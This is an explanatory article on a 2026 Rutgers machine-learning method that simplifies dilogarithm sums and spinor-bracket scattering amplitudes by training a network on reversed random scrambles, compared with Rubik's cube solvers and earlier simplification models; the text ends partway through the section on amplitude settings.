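# The Rutgers AI method that simplifies particle-physics equations by unscrambling them like a Rubik's cube

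## The announcement and the equations it concerns

Learning to unscramble is a machine-learning method for shortening long mathematical expressions without changing their value. David Shih, a particle physicist at Rutgers University in New Jersey, posted a preprint about the method in March 2026 as sole author. A small neural network picks a rewriting rule and a place in the expression to apply it, then repeats this on the result until the expression is short. Shih tested the method on two kinds of expression from particle-collision calculations, and it simplified nearly all of his test cases.

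Rutgers' news site brought the work to a wider public on 6 April 2026 with a feature titled *When Your Research Partner Is Actually Artificial Intelligence* (Rutgers, 2026). Much of it describes the division of labour, in which the AI system Claude Code did the hands-on research and Shih supervised. It also traces the idea to the years Shih had spent solving Rubik's Cubes with his children. He told the university that "an analogy between mathematical simplification and solving Rubik's Cubes was key". "Both can be viewed as scrambling and unscrambling problems," he said.

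Anyone can scramble a solved Rubik's cube with random twists, and anyone who writes down the twists can undo them in reverse order. Restoring a cube that somebody else scrambled is much harder. Simplifying mathematical expressions is similar. An identity is an equation that always holds, so a person can use it to replace part of an expression with something that looks different but has the same value. Each such replacement is a move. Random moves soon turn a short expression into a long one, which is what scrambling means here, and simplifying means getting back to the short one. In *Adventures with Agentic AI (in particle physics)*, a set of slides for a June 2026 seminar, Shih (2026) labelled the step from simple to complicated "easy" and the step from complicated to simple "hard". The slides credit previous work on simplification for the view of long expressions as scrambled short ones,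 and work on programs that solve the cube for the trick of learning from reversed scrambles.

Simplifying an expression differs from solving a Rubik's cube in two ways. An expression grows as it is scrambled, and each new term adds possible moves, while a cube keeps the same stickers and the same few twists. A physicist who starts from a real calculation also usually does not know how short the answer can get, whereas everybody knows what a solved cube looks like.

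### Long calculations and short answers

A scattering amplitude is the quantity from which physicists compute the probability of a particle collision's outcome. It depends on the particles' momenta, and an amplitude involving n particles, incoming and outgoing combined, is called an n-point amplitude. The textbook way to calculate one is to draw every process that could lead from the incoming particles to the outgoing ones, turn each drawing (a Feynman diagram) into a formula by fixed rules, and add up the formulas. Diagrams without closed loops give the tree-level amplitude, which is a first approximation. Diagrams with loops give corrections to it, and each loop adds an integral to evaluate.

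The sum can be very long. Cheung, Dersy and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning the Simplicity of Scattering Amplitudes*, give the example of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Tree-level scattering of five gluons is a fairly simple process, yet its diagrams produce hundreds of terms. Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found in 1986 that these terms add up to a single term, and that the same holds for a family of amplitudes with any number of gluons.

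Most of the length comes from the way the amplitude is calculated. To write down the formula for a diagram, a physicist has to make some choices that have no physical meaning, such as a reference direction for describing each gluon's polarisation. The final amplitude cannot depend on those choices, so their contributions must cancel in the sum, but the diagram rules do not carry out the cancellation. The same five-gluon amplitude can come out with a handful of terms or more than two hundred, depending only on the reference directions. Shih gave Rutgers a more general reason to hope for short answers, the theory's underlying symmetries and structures, but these do not guarantee a short answer in any particular calculation.

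Short forms have helped physicists notice connections between theories. Cheung and colleagues trace several later discoveries to the Parke–Taylor result. Other physicists noticed that the same formula describes quantities in a two-dimensional field theory, and Edward Witten used it to connect the theory of gluons to a type of string theory. Physicists found the "double copy", a relation between different theories' amplitudes, by closely studying finished amplitudes, and they would have had little chance of spotting it in hundreds of uncancelled terms.

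A short formula also takes less computing power to evaluate, which matters when a program evaluates it for millions of simulated collisions. It tends to be more accurate too, as Rutgers explained, because it avoids combining very large numbers that nearly cancel. Suppose a computer stores about 16 digits of every number, and two terms of around a trillion each (10¹²) should cancel to leave an answer near 1. The rounding error in each term is then around 0.0001, so only about four digits of the answer are right. Cancelling the large terms algebraically beforehand avoids this error.

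### Sums of dilogarithms

One of Shih's two test problems comes from loop integrals. Working these out often means integrating a logarithm, and then the result of that, and so on. The dilogarithm is what the first such step gives:

Li₂(x) = −∫₀ˣ ln(1−z)/z dz

For x between −1 and 1, the dilogarithm equals the sum x + x²/4 + x³/9 + x⁴/16 + …, where each power of x is divided by the square of its exponent. The result of a loop calculation may contain many dilogarithms of complicated fractions. Dersy, Schwartz and Zhang (2022), in *Simplifying Polylogarithms with Machine Learning*, mention applications with on the order of a thousand dilogarithms.

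They set the problem that Shih later took over, which was to use three identities to find the shortest sum equivalent to a given sum of dilogarithms. Each dilogarithm in the given sum has a whole-number or fractional coefficient and a ratio of polynomials in x as its argument.

| Identity | Full equation | What is left without logarithms and constants |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Li₂(x) = −Li₂(1−x) + π²/6 − ln(x) ln(1−x) | Li₂(x) → −Li₂(1−x) |
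| Inversion | Li₂(x) = −Li₂(1/x) − π²/6 − ½ ln²(−x) | Li₂(x) → −Li₂(1/x) |
| Duplication | Li₂(x) = −Li₂(−x) + ½ Li₂(x²) | Li₂(x) → −Li₂(−x) + ½ Li₂(x²) |

Duplication is the easiest to check. In the series for Li₂(x) + Li₂(−x), the odd powers cancel and the even powers double, leaving half the series for Li₂(x²).

The programs work with the right-hand column. Dersy and colleagues dropped the logarithms and the multiples of π² because these are easy to simplify by ordinary means, and a program that records its moves can restore the dropped terms at the end. In this problem, an "expression equal to zero" is therefore one whose dilogarithms all cancel, though some logarithms may remain.

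Repeatedly applying reflection and inversion to Li₂(x) produces only six arguments: x, 1−x, 1/x, 1/(1−x), (x−1)/x and x/(x−1). If reflection and inversion were the only identities, a program could try all six arguments for every term and see which terms match. Duplication rules out this approach because it introduces x², then x⁴, and so on without end, and each new argument has its own reflections and inversions.

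All three rules have a common ancestor in the five-term identity. Leaving out logarithms and constants again, it reads

Li₂(x) + Li₂(y) + Li₂((1−x)/(1−xy)) + Li₂(1−xy) + Li₂((1−y)/(1−xy)) = 0.

Mathematicians expect every dilogarithm identity in one variable to follow from the five-term identity by a suitable choice of y. For example, setting y = x gives 2 Li₂(x) + 2 Li₂(1/(1+x)) + Li₂(1−x²) = 0. Inversion followed by reflection turns Li₂(1/(1+x)) into Li₂(−x), and reflection turns Li₂(1−x²) into −Li₂(x²), which gives the duplication rule. The three rules in the table are therefore only some of the possible identities, and another choice of y might produce one that shortens an expression they cannot.

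A real calculation shows what is at stake. When a photon scatters off an electron (Compton scattering), the first correction to the total rate contains an integral that Dersy and colleagues worked out by the standard method. They got four dilogarithms and several products of logarithms, with the complex numbers (1 ± i√3)/2 scattered through them, although the integral itself is an ordinary real number. The whole thing reduces to

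−⅓ Li₂(−r³) + Li₂(−r) − ½ ln²(r) + π²/18,

where r is a simple function of the collision energy. They knew of no software that would do both the integration and the simplification automatically.

In slides, Shih calls the dilogarithm problem a toy version of simplifying loop integrals. That description is fair, because real integrals can depend on several variables and involve functions beyond the dilogarithm. Dersy and colleagues defended the toy problem by arguing that a method that fails on it has no hope with real integrals.

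### Amplitudes in spinor brackets

The other test problem concerns tree-level amplitudes for massless particles such as gluons. The momentum of a massless particle factors into two spinors, which are pairs of complex numbers, one "left-handed" and one "right-handed". Spinor brackets combine the spinors of two particles into one number. The angle bracket ⟨ij⟩ uses the left-handed spinors of particles i and j, and the square bracket [ij] uses the right-handed ones. Swapping the labels flips the sign, ⟨ji⟩ = −⟨ij⟩, so ⟨ii⟩ = 0. Together, the two brackets give the ordinary product of the momenta, pᵢ·pⱼ = ½⟨ij⟩[ji]. When two particles move in nearly the same direction, both of their brackets are close to zero.

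In this notation the Parke–Taylor formula is

A = ⟨ij⟩⁴ / (⟨12⟩⟨23⟩⟨34⟩ … ⟨n1⟩),

where i and j are the two gluons whose spin points against their motion, while for all the others it points along it (taking every particle as incoming). For five gluons, with numbers 1 and 2 as the odd ones out, one factor of ⟨12⟩ cancels and leaves ⟨12⟩³ / (⟨23⟩⟨34⟩⟨45⟩⟨51⟩).

Brackets obey identities of their own, and Cheung and colleagues used three families of them, as Shih did after them.

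The Schouten identity is ⟨ij⟩⟨kl⟩ = ⟨il⟩⟨kj⟩ + ⟨ik⟩⟨jl⟩, and the same relation holds for square brackets. It is true because spinors have only two components, so any three are linearly dependent. For example, if the spinor of particle i has the components 1 and zᵢ, then ⟨ij⟩ is zᵢ − zⱼ. For four particles with z = 0, 1, 2 and 3, ⟨12⟩⟨34⟩ is (−1)(−1) = 1, and ⟨14⟩⟨32⟩ + ⟨13⟩⟨24⟩ is (−3)(1) + (−2)(−2), which is also 1.

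Momentum conservation requires the momenta of all the particles to add up to zero. In brackets this becomes ⟨i1⟩[1k] + ⟨i2⟩[2k] + … + ⟨in⟩[nk] = 0 for any choice of i and k. Take four particles with i = 1 and k = 3. The terms with ⟨11⟩ and [33] vanish, and what remains is

⟨12⟩[23] + ⟨14⟩[43] = 0.

When these two terms appear next to each other in a four-point calculation, they cancel, even though they share no bracket.

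The momentum-squared identities come from splitting the particles into two groups. The total momentum of one group is minus that of the other, so their squares are equal. For five particles in groups of two and three, this gives ⟨12⟩[21] = ⟨34⟩[43] + ⟨35⟩[53] + ⟨45⟩[54]. For four particles in two pairs, it gives ⟨14⟩[14] = ⟨23⟩[23]. The four-particle identity also follows from applying momentum conservation twice, which gives ⟨12⟩[23] = ⟨14⟩[34] and ⟨12⟩[14] = ⟨23⟩[34]. Multiplying the first equation by [14] and the second by [23] makes their left sides equal. The squared identities are therefore redundant in principle, but Cheung and colleagues kept them as short cuts.

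Cheung and colleagues also give a slightly larger example, a five-point expression whose numerator is

(−⟨12⟩²[12][15] − ⟨13⟩⟨24⟩[13][45] + ⟨13⟩⟨24⟩[14][35] − ⟨13⟩⟨24⟩[15][34]) ⟨12⟩

and whose denominator is ⟨15⟩⟨23⟩⟨34⟩⟨45⟩[12][15]. Three of the four terms share the factor ⟨13⟩⟨24⟩. What multiplies it is −[13][45] + [14][35] − [15][34], and by the Schouten identity for square brackets that is exactly zero. Only the term with ⟨12⟩² survives, its [12][15] cancels against the denominator, and the result is −⟨12⟩³ / (⟨15⟩⟨23⟩⟨34⟩⟨45⟩), which is the Parke–Taylor formula for five gluons.

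This example also shows where rounding errors come from. Suppose particles 1 and 5 move in almost the same direction, so that ⟨15⟩ and [15] are both tiny. In the long form, the terms with [13][45] and [14][35] have both of these brackets in the denominator, so they become far larger than the answer and nearly cancel. Of these two brackets, the short form has only ⟨15⟩ in the denominator, and it has no terms that need to cancel.

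### Why finding the short form is hard

That last example took a single move, which an experienced person can spot. Longer expressions allow far too many moves to try them all. A two-term dilogarithm sum allows six moves, since each of the three identities can act on either term. Even if the number of terms never grew, there would be about 60 million possible sequences of ten moves. Amplitudes allow many more moves, because each move has to specify a bracket, the terms to change and the other particles involved in the identity. Shih put the number of possible moves at about 1,400 for four-point expressions, 4,000 for five-point and 30,000 for six-point. At six points, there are some 900 million ways to choose two moves in a row.

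A program could cut this down by keeping only the moves that make the expression shorter. Sometimes that works. In 2 Li₂(x) + Li₂(1−x), reflecting the term with Li₂(x) gives −2 Li₂(1−x) + Li₂(1−x), which is just −Li₂(1−x), while inverting it leaves two terms and duplicating it makes three. But take

Li₂(x) − Li₂(1+x) + ½ Li₂(1−x²).

The sum Li₂(x) − Li₂(1+x) + ½ Li₂(1−x²) is zero, but none of the nine possible moves shortens it. The six reflections and inversions leave three terms and the three duplications make four, so the program would stop where it started. Duplicating Li₂(x) gives the four terms −Li₂(−x) + ½ Li₂(x²) − Li₂(1+x) + ½ Li₂(1−x²). Reflecting Li₂(x²) then cancels two of them, and reflecting Li₂(−x) cancels the rest. Another route starts with two reflections and never exceeds three terms, but those reflections leave the length unchanged, so it can't be used to tell that they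 help. Dersy and colleagues compare such moves to a sacrifice in chess, which looks like a mistake until a move or two later.

Changing the notation does not remove the difficulty either. The Schouten identity holds automatically in some variables for amplitudes, such as the numbers zᵢ above, but momentum conservation still has to be imposed on them. Other variables, called momentum twistors, build in momentum conservation. However, each has four components, so any five of them satisfy a higher-dimensional version of the Schouten identity, which brings back the ambiguity. Cheung and colleagues argued that any finite set of components has this problem, and in 2024 they knew of no standard procedure for choosing the moves that simplify an amplitude.

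The "symbol" of an expression helps physicists simplify dilogarithms. It is a kind of shorthand in which all the identities reduce to the rule that the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Physicists used it to cut one two-loop, six-point result from 17 pages to a few lines. Computing the symbol is routine, but Dersy and colleagues describe turning a simplified symbol back into functions as a matter of intuition and educated guesswork.

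It can even be unclear when to stop simplifying. Cheung and colleagues made their test problems by scrambling short expressions, so each problem had a known answer. Their program still found a shorter expression than that answer in 63% of four-particle cases, compared with 7% for five particles and 2.5% for six. Four-point brackets satisfy so many relations that the starting expression is often not the shortest.

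### The machine-learning terms

Chess players and algebraists have a feel for what to try in this sort of problem because they have seen many positions. Machine learning can give a computer program something similar. A training procedure extracts the rules for choosing a move from examples, instead of the programmer writing them.

A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input list of numbers (here, an encoded expression) into another list. Training means repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring how far its output is from the desired one, and changing all the weights slightly to reduce the error.

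A transformer is a type of neural network that engineers first built to translate between languages. It represents each item of its input, such as a word or a mathematical symbol, as a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates that list with information from all the other items. This suits algebra, where terms that cancel may be far apart in an expression. However, because the network compares every item with every other, doubling the length of the input roughly quadruples the computation.

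There are two main ways to use such a network for simplification. A one-shot model takes the long expression and writes out a short one directly. Its design doesn't guarantee that the two are equal, so somebody has to check, usually by putting numbers into both. A policy network takes the current expression and gives a probability to each possible next move. Ordinary algebra software then carries out the chosen move, and the network gets the new expression. Each move applies an identity, so a bad choice can make the expression longer but cannot change its value. Shih's method uses a policy network, and the unscrambling model consists of that trained network and the rules for choosing moves.

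A policy network can learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The program tries moves, receives a reward when it achieves something, such as reaching its shortest expression so far, and adjusts its weights to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. Shih attributes this approach's poor results in simplification to how rarely the rewards come. If the right path includes several moves that don't shorten the expression, the program must make all of them by chance, in the correct order, before it learns anything.

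The alternative is to train the network to imitate examples. It gets an expression together with a correct next move, and training raises the probability it assigns to that move. The network learns from every step, but nobody has a library of several hundred thousand expert simplifications to train it on. Shih's solution is to scramble expressions with random moves and record each one, like a cube player listing the twists that scrambled a cube. Reversing the recorded moves gives a worked solution.

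After training, the program still needs a rule for turning the network's probabilities into moves. A greedy program takes the most probable move every time. This move isn't always the one that shortens the expression most, because a well-trained network can give its highest probability to a move that lengthens the expression first. If a greedy program goes wrong early on, it has no other expression to fall back on.

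Beam search keeps several candidate expressions at each step, 20 in the version that Shih set up for loop integrals. The program applies the network's 20 top-ranked moves to each expression, which produces up to 400 new ones. It then ranks these by a measure of how complicated they are, keeps the best 20 and repeats the process. In the three-term example above, a beam of that size would have room for all nine results of the first move, including the four-term one that leads to zero. Beam search takes more computing time, because each step requires up to 20 times as many runs of the network and 400 times as much algebra.

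## Earlier programs for solving the cube and for simplifying equations

Shih's method combines two older lines of research. Computer scientists had trained neural networks to solve the Rubik's cube using cubes scrambled from the solved state, and particle physicists had trained networks to simplify dilogarithm sums and amplitudes. The physicists also scrambled expressions, but only to produce problems with known answers, and they did not use the intermediate steps.

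### Learning to solve a cube from scrambles

A standard cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible positions, only one of which is solved, so a program that starts from a scrambled cube and learns by trial and error will almost never receive a reward. DeepCubeA, the program described in *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search* (Agostinelli, McAleer and Shmakov, 2019), avoids this problem by training on cubes that it makes by applying 1 to 30 random quarter turns to a solved cube.

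DeepCubeA's network takes the colours of the 54 stickers and gives a single number, an estimate of how many turns the cube is from solved. The number of scrambling turns would be a poor target for this estimate, because random turns partly undo each other, and no cube is more than 26 quarter turns from solved however long the scramble. The program instead works out a target from the network's own estimates. It tries all 12 possible turns, runs the network on each result, and computes

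target = 1 + the smallest of the 12 estimates.

The estimate for the solved cube is always 0, so a cube one turn away gets a target of 1. Once the network has learned those cubes, the ones two turns away get a target of 2, and the network gradually learns correct values for cubes further from the solved one. Training took 36 hours and used 10 billion positions.

To solve a cube, DeepCubeA keeps a list of the positions it has reached and scores each one by adding 0.6 times the number of turns made so far to a neural network's estimate of the number still to go. It takes the 10,000 positions with the lowest scores, tries every turn from each, adds the results to the list and repeats. This procedure, called A* search, would be certain to find a shortest solution if the turns already made had full weight and the estimates were never too high. The lower weight saves memory but makes some solutions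 longer, and the network's estimate was too high for about a third of the positions that Agostinelli and colleagues checked.

DeepCubeA solved all 1,000 test cubes, and 60.3% of its solutions were as short as possible. Most of the others were two turns too long. It took 24 seconds per cube on average, while its predecessor, introduced in *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge* (2018), took a median of 10 minutes. A hand-built solver did better on the same cubes, finding a shortest solution every time in about two seconds, but it relies on 182 gigabytes of lookup tables and a detailed mathematical theory of the cube. DeepCubeA needs neither, which matters for algebra, where physicists have no comparable tables or theory.

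Takano (2021), in *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube*, dropped the distance estimate. Takano's network has almost the same design as DeepCubeA's, but it outputs 12 numbers instead of one. Each is the probability that a particular turn was the last one in the scramble. The program undoes the predicted turn, runs the network on the new position, and repeats this until the cube is solved.

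Random scrambles can teach a network to solve cubes efficiently, even though a scramble can take a roundabout route, because any particular short scramble is more likely than any particular long one. If all 12 turns are equally likely, a given sequence of two turns comes up on average once in 144 attempts, and a given sequence of four comes up once in 20,736. If both lead to the same position, the short one appears in training 144 times as often. Short routes do not always dominate, however, because many different long routes can together outnumber a short one. Takano's solver therefore uses beam search, which ranks whole sequences of turns by multiplying the probabilities along each, instead of relying on the single most probable turn.

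With a very wide beam of 262,144 positions, Takano's solver found a shortest solution for 69.6% of DeepCubeA's test cubes. Takano also claimed to use less training data, 2 billion examples against DeepCubeA's 10 billion, but the two count examples differently. Each of Takano's examples is a whole scramble of 26 turns, so the network trained on 52 billion positions. DeepCubeA had to run its network on 12 neighbours of every position it trained on. The two methods are therefore closer in training computation than the example counts suggest.

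Shih (2026), in *Learning to Unscramble*, cites both solvers, but Takano's is more similar to Shih's because both train a policy network to imitate reversed scrambles. DeepCubeA instead uses a form of reinforcement learning to estimate distances. The difference matters more in algebra than on the cube. A policy network needs only one run to choose a move, while a program that chooses by estimated distance has to carry out every possible move and run its network on each result. That takes 12 runs for a cube and around 30,000 for a six-point amplitude, with algebra to do before each one.

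Distance estimates have since done very well on the cube. Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes*, combined a distance estimate with beam search and found a shortest solution for over 98% of standard cubes. Their solver was also the first learned one to work on 4×4×4 and 5×5×5 cubes. *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks* (2026) reported a method that learns probabilities for moves and solves every 2×2×2 test cube greedily, whereas the solver from Chervov and colleagues needed a wider beam to solve them all. Neither approach is clearly better on the cube, so the case for using a policy network in algebra depends mainly on the number of possible moves.

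### Reinforcement learning on dilogarithms

Dersy and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning, on sums of dilogarithms that reduce to zero. They made each problem by writing down terms that obviously cancel and applying up to seven random identities. One of their problems was

5/2 Li₂(1/x²) − 5 Li₂(1−x) − 5 Li₂(−1/x).

The expression comes from 5 Li₂(1−x) − 5 Li₂(1−x), with the second term left unchanged. Reflecting the first term gives −5 Li₂(x), inverting that gives 5 Li₂(1/x), and duplicating that gives −5 Li₂(−1/x) + 5/2 Li₂(1/x²). The program received only the final expression and had to reduce it to zero by trial and error.

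At each step the program could reflect, invert or duplicate the first term of the sum, or move on to the next term. Dersy and colleagues first penalized it for long expressions, but it then mostly avoided duplication, because a badly chosen duplication immediately makes the sum longer. They switched to giving it one point whenever the sum became shorter than it had yet been in that attempt, and nothing otherwise. In some versions the program also lost a quarter of a point for repeating an identity without shortening the sum, to discourage it from reflecting the same term back and forth.

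They trained four versions on 13,500 expressions, using two ways of encoding an expression, each with and without the penalty for repetition. The results on 1,500 new expressions were as follows.

| Method | Solved | Expressions computed per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 13% | 8.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, greedy | 50–59% | 5.3–8.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, beam of 3 | 78–89% | 14.7–20.3 |
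| Best-first search, no training | 91% | 39.3 |

Even a small beam search did much better than greedy play, which indicates that the network often ranked a wrong move first and a good move second.

Best-first search always continues from the expression that scores best so far on some fixed measure. Dersy and colleagues used a simple version that never returns to an expression it has passed over. It tries all three identities on every term, keeps the result with the fewest dilogarithms, and repeats this up to ten times. When the best results tie, it applies the reflection identity to the first term and moves it to the back of the queue.

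This is enough to solve the sum Li₂(x) − Li₂(1+x) + ½ Li₂(1−x²), which a program that accepts only shortening moves cannot solve. The search reflects the three terms in turn, which gives −Li₂(1−x) + Li₂(−x) − ½ Li₂(x²). Duplicating Li₂(−x) then gives −Li₂(x) + ½ Li₂(x²), the terms with x² cancel, and one more reflection leaves zero. The search takes five moves where three would do, and it computes 42 expressions to choose them.

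Reinforcement learning never solved more problems than this simple search, but it needed to examine only about half as many expressions. Dersy and colleagues argued that this advantage would grow for longer sums, because the search tries every identity on every term. But they had given the program an easy version of the task, in which every answer was zero, and they expected training to be much harder when the answer was unknown.

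### Writing out the answer in one go

Their second approach was a one-shot model, which treats simplification as a kind of translation. They wrote each expression as a sequence of "words", such as "add", "2", "polylog" and "x". A transformer takes the words of the scrambled expression and produces the words of the simple one, one at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, based on the input and the words it has already produced. The correct answer is the expression before scrambling, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each correct next word. Dersy and colleagues trained their model on about 2.5 million pairs of scrambled and simple expressions.

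This training never computes the value of an expression. An answer with one wrong sign scores almost as well as a perfect one, since all the other words are right, but it may be a different function. In one of their examples, the correct answer was 4 Li₂(−x²+2x−1). Four of the model's five best guesses were equal to it, apart from logarithms and constants. The fifth was −4 Li₂(−1/(x²+2x+1)), which would have been right with −2x in place of +2x. The model can write any expression, including ones that no sequence of identities would produce from the input. Dersy and colleagues also saw an advantage in this freedom, because the model is not confined to identities listed in advance.

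Dersy and colleagues checked each answer by comparing its symbol with that of the known answer. By this standard the model was right 91% of the time, and 92% when they first put all the simple expressions into a standard form. The test was harder than the one for reinforcement learning, since up to ten identities had been applied to the expressions, which could reduce to as many as three dilogarithms, so the 92% can't be compared directly with the 89% and 91% in the table. They gave no figure for best-first search on the harder test, so it is unclear whether their one-shot model was better than a search without training.

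The evidence for one-shot models was stronger on a related task, turning a symbol back into a function. Dersy and colleagues' algorithm for dilogarithms succeeded in 59% of test cases. A one-shot model's first guess was right in 82% of cases, and at least one of its five best guesses was right in 91%. It did nearly as well on the next two functions in the same family, for which they had no algorithm. Wrong guesses do little harm here because a guess can be checked by comparing its symbol with the original.

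Cheung and colleagues used only one-shot models for amplitudes. They argued that learning a sequence of moves gets harder as expressions get larger and the number of identities grows. Their simple expressions had at most three terms over a common denominator, and they scrambled each with one to three identities. To apply an identity, they either rewrote a bracket already in the expression or inserted a factor such as ⟨12⟩/⟨12⟩, or a pair of terms that cancel, and rewrote part of that. They trained separate networks for four, five and six particles, on 10 million pairs.

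Cheung and colleagues checked each answer by putting two random sets of momenta into the original and simplified expressions, and accepted it if the results agreed to nine digits. Their program could therefore produce many answers, discard the wrong ones and keep the shortest of the rest.

| Number of guesses | Four-point | Five-point | Six-point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 90.0% | 93.1% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 95.9% | 96.9% |
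| 100 | 99.6% | 98.7% | 99.1% |

The first two rows are for beam search, and the last is for beam search combined with random sampling. The percentages measure source-relative success, which requires the output to have the same value as the input and be simpler. This standard is lenient because an expression that could shrink to one term counts as a success even if the model leaves three.

The scores also depend heavily on how far the expression is from its simple form. With 20 guesses, the five-point model simplified 99.9% of expressions that were one identity away, 98.7% at two and 93.6% at three. Its success rate fell to 74.0% at four and 46.2% at five, which were longer scrambles than any it had seen in training. Training a new model on scrambles of up to five identities helped, but it did not bring the success rate back to 99%, and doubling the training set to 20 million pairs made little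 difference. The number of possible scrambled forms grows quickly with each identity, and a one-shot model has to undo the whole scramble at once, whereas a policy network only has to find the next move.

### Where the comparison with the cube breaks down

Dersy and colleagues had already mentioned DeepCubeA in 2022, when they discussed how to improve their reinforcement learning, but they were cautious about the comparison. On the cube all turns are much alike, whereas duplication tends to lengthen an expression if the program uses it at the wrong moment. They also found generally only one route back to the simple form, apart from routes that contained loops.

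A more basic difference is that a cube has a single solved position, while an expression can have many equally simple forms. Reflection and inversion give six versions of any one dilogarithm, so a sum of three unrelated dilogarithms has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 versions, all with three terms. Only 53% of the one-shot model's answers were identical to the stored ones, but most of the others were correct answers in a different form. Amplitudes can have the same ambiguity. For four particles, momentum conservation gives ⟨12⟩[23] = ⟨14⟩[34], so ⟨12⟩/⟨14⟩ and [34]/[23] are the same number, and neither is simpler than the other.

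Takano listed a known goal as a requirement of the method, but in algebra the goal is not known in advance. This also makes it unclear what a DeepCubeA-style distance should measure. Shih gets around this by starting the scrambles from many different simple expressions instead of one. Each scramble then has its own goal, and the network only needs to learn the next move towards it, without having to identify the final expression.

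Scramble length is another problem. Takano used 26 turns because no cube needs more than that to solve, and warned that a network trained on shorter scrambles would not handle the hardest cubes. Sums of dilogarithms have no such limit on the number of moves needed. A single move can remove at most three terms, one by replacing it and two by cancellation, so a sum of 300 dilogarithms that reduces to zero takes at least 100 moves. A simplifier therefore has to work on some expressions that are further from their simple form than any it was trained on.

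Scrambled expressions may not resemble the ones physicists want to simplify. Random turns can reach every position of a cube, but Cheung and colleagues pointed out that their scrambling might not reach every expression that a real calculation produces. So they also tested their networks on gluon and graviton amplitudes from standard calculations. The one-shot model struggled with inputs of more than about ten terms, so they added a second network to pick out small groups of terms that were likely to combine. Together, the networks fully simplified 99% of the four-point amplitudes and 97% of the five-point amplitudes with fewer than 50 terms, but less than half of those with more than 100.

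## How scrambled expressions become training examples

Cheung and colleagues made their training pairs backwards, choosing a short answer and then building a long problem from it, because they had no dependable way to simplify long amplitudes for use as examples. Shih does the same, but also keeps every expression in between. The procedure has three steps:

1. Write down a simple expression, the target.
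2. Apply random identities to it one at a time, and save the expression after each.
3. Read the saved list from last to first. For each expression, find a move that turns it into the next one on the reversed list.

Shih calls the result an oracle trajectory. An oracle, in this sense, is a source that always knows a correct move.

The third step takes more work than it would on a cube, where you undo a turn by turning the same face back. In algebra, the move that undoes another may act on a different term, so the program tries every possible move and keeps whichever one reproduces the earlier expression. It does this only while preparing the training data.

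### A worked example

Take 3 Li₂(x) as the target, and add a pair of terms that cancel:

3 Li₂(x) + 2 Li₂(x+1) − 2 Li₂(x+1)

Suppose the program happens to choose the following three moves.

| Scrambling move | Expression afterwards |
|---|---|
| Invert −2 Li₂(x+1) | 3 Li₂(x) + 2 Li₂(x+1) + 2 Li₂(1/(x+1)) |
| Reflect 2 Li₂(1/(x+1)) | 3 Li₂(x) + 2 Li₂(x+1) − 2 Li₂(x/(x+1)) |
| Duplicate 3 Li₂(x) | 2 Li₂(x+1) − 2 Li₂(x/(x+1)) − 3 Li₂(−x) + (3/2) Li₂(x²) |

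The reflection uses the fact that 1 − 1/(x+1) = x/(x+1).

To reverse the last move, the program starts from the four-term expression and tries all twelve moves. The next table shows how many terms each move leaves.

| Term | Reflect | Invert | Duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Li₂(x+1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| −2 Li₂(x/(x+1)) | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| −3 Li₂(−x) | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| (3/2) Li₂(x²) | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Three of the twelve moves shorten the expression, but only one gives back the expression before the duplication. That move is to duplicate −3 Li₂(−x). Since (−x)² = x², the duplication rule turns this term into

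3 Li₂(x) − (3/2) Li₂(x²),

and the second part cancels the (3/2) Li₂(x²) already in the sum. Duplication therefore reverses duplication, but only when it acts on the term with −x, which the first duplication created.

The other two scrambling moves are easier to reverse, because reflection and inversion each undo themselves. The whole trajectory gives three training examples:

| Expression | Correct move |
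|---|---|
| 2 Li₂(x+1) − 2 Li₂(x/(x+1)) − 3 Li₂(−x) + (3/2) Li₂(x²) | Duplicate −3 Li₂(−x) |
| 3 Li₂(x) + 2 Li₂(x+1) − 2 Li₂(x/(x+1)) | Reflect −2 Li₂(x/(x+1)) |
| 3 Li₂(x) + 2 Li₂(x+1) + 2 Li₂(1/(x+1)) | Invert 2 Li₂(1/(x+1)) |

The last move produces −2 Li₂(x+1), which cancels the remaining term of the pair and leaves 3 Li₂(x). In training, the network gets each of these expressions without the rest of the trajectory.

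Some scrambling moves cannot be undone in one move. If a sum contains 3 Li₂(x) + 2 Li₂(1−x), reflecting the first term merges the two into −Li₂(1−x), and no single move can split that term again. The search then finds no reversing move, so there is no correct move to record for that step.

### Settings for dilogarithms

Shih took the ranges for the random choices from Dersy and colleagues. Each starting argument is a ratio of two polynomials of degree at most 2, with whole-number coefficients between −2 and 2, which allows about 7,000 different arguments. They kept the degrees low because each duplication squares the argument, so two can turn a degree-2 polynomial into one of degree 8. The number in front of each dilogarithm is between 1 and 8, with either sign.

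Shih generated 25,000 trajectories for each size of target.

| Terms in the target | Cancelling pairs added | Maximum number of scrambling moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 |

The pairs give the network practice at removing terms completely. If a pair were left unchanged, its two halves would cancel as soon as the program collected like terms, so the recipe from Dersy and colleagues applies at least one identity to every pair. The generator also never applies the same identity to the same term twice in a row, because a second reflection or inversion would undo the first.

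The 100,000 trajectories break up into about 478,000 single steps, an average of just under five each. These trajectories are a tiny sample of what such a generator can produce. Dersy and colleagues estimated that theirs could make around 10¹⁹ distinct expressions, even though it only made sums that reduce to zero. The network will rarely see the same expression twice, so it has to learn patterns that carry over to new ones.

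### Settings for amplitudes

For amplitudes, Shih adapted the procedure from Cheung and colleagues. A target has one to three terms over a common denominator. To make the first term of an n-particle target, the program draws between 1 and 2n random brackets for the numerator and does the same for the denominator. Angle and square brackets are equally likely. The program also raises each bracket to a random power, which is 1 about 83% of the time and 2 about 13% of the time.

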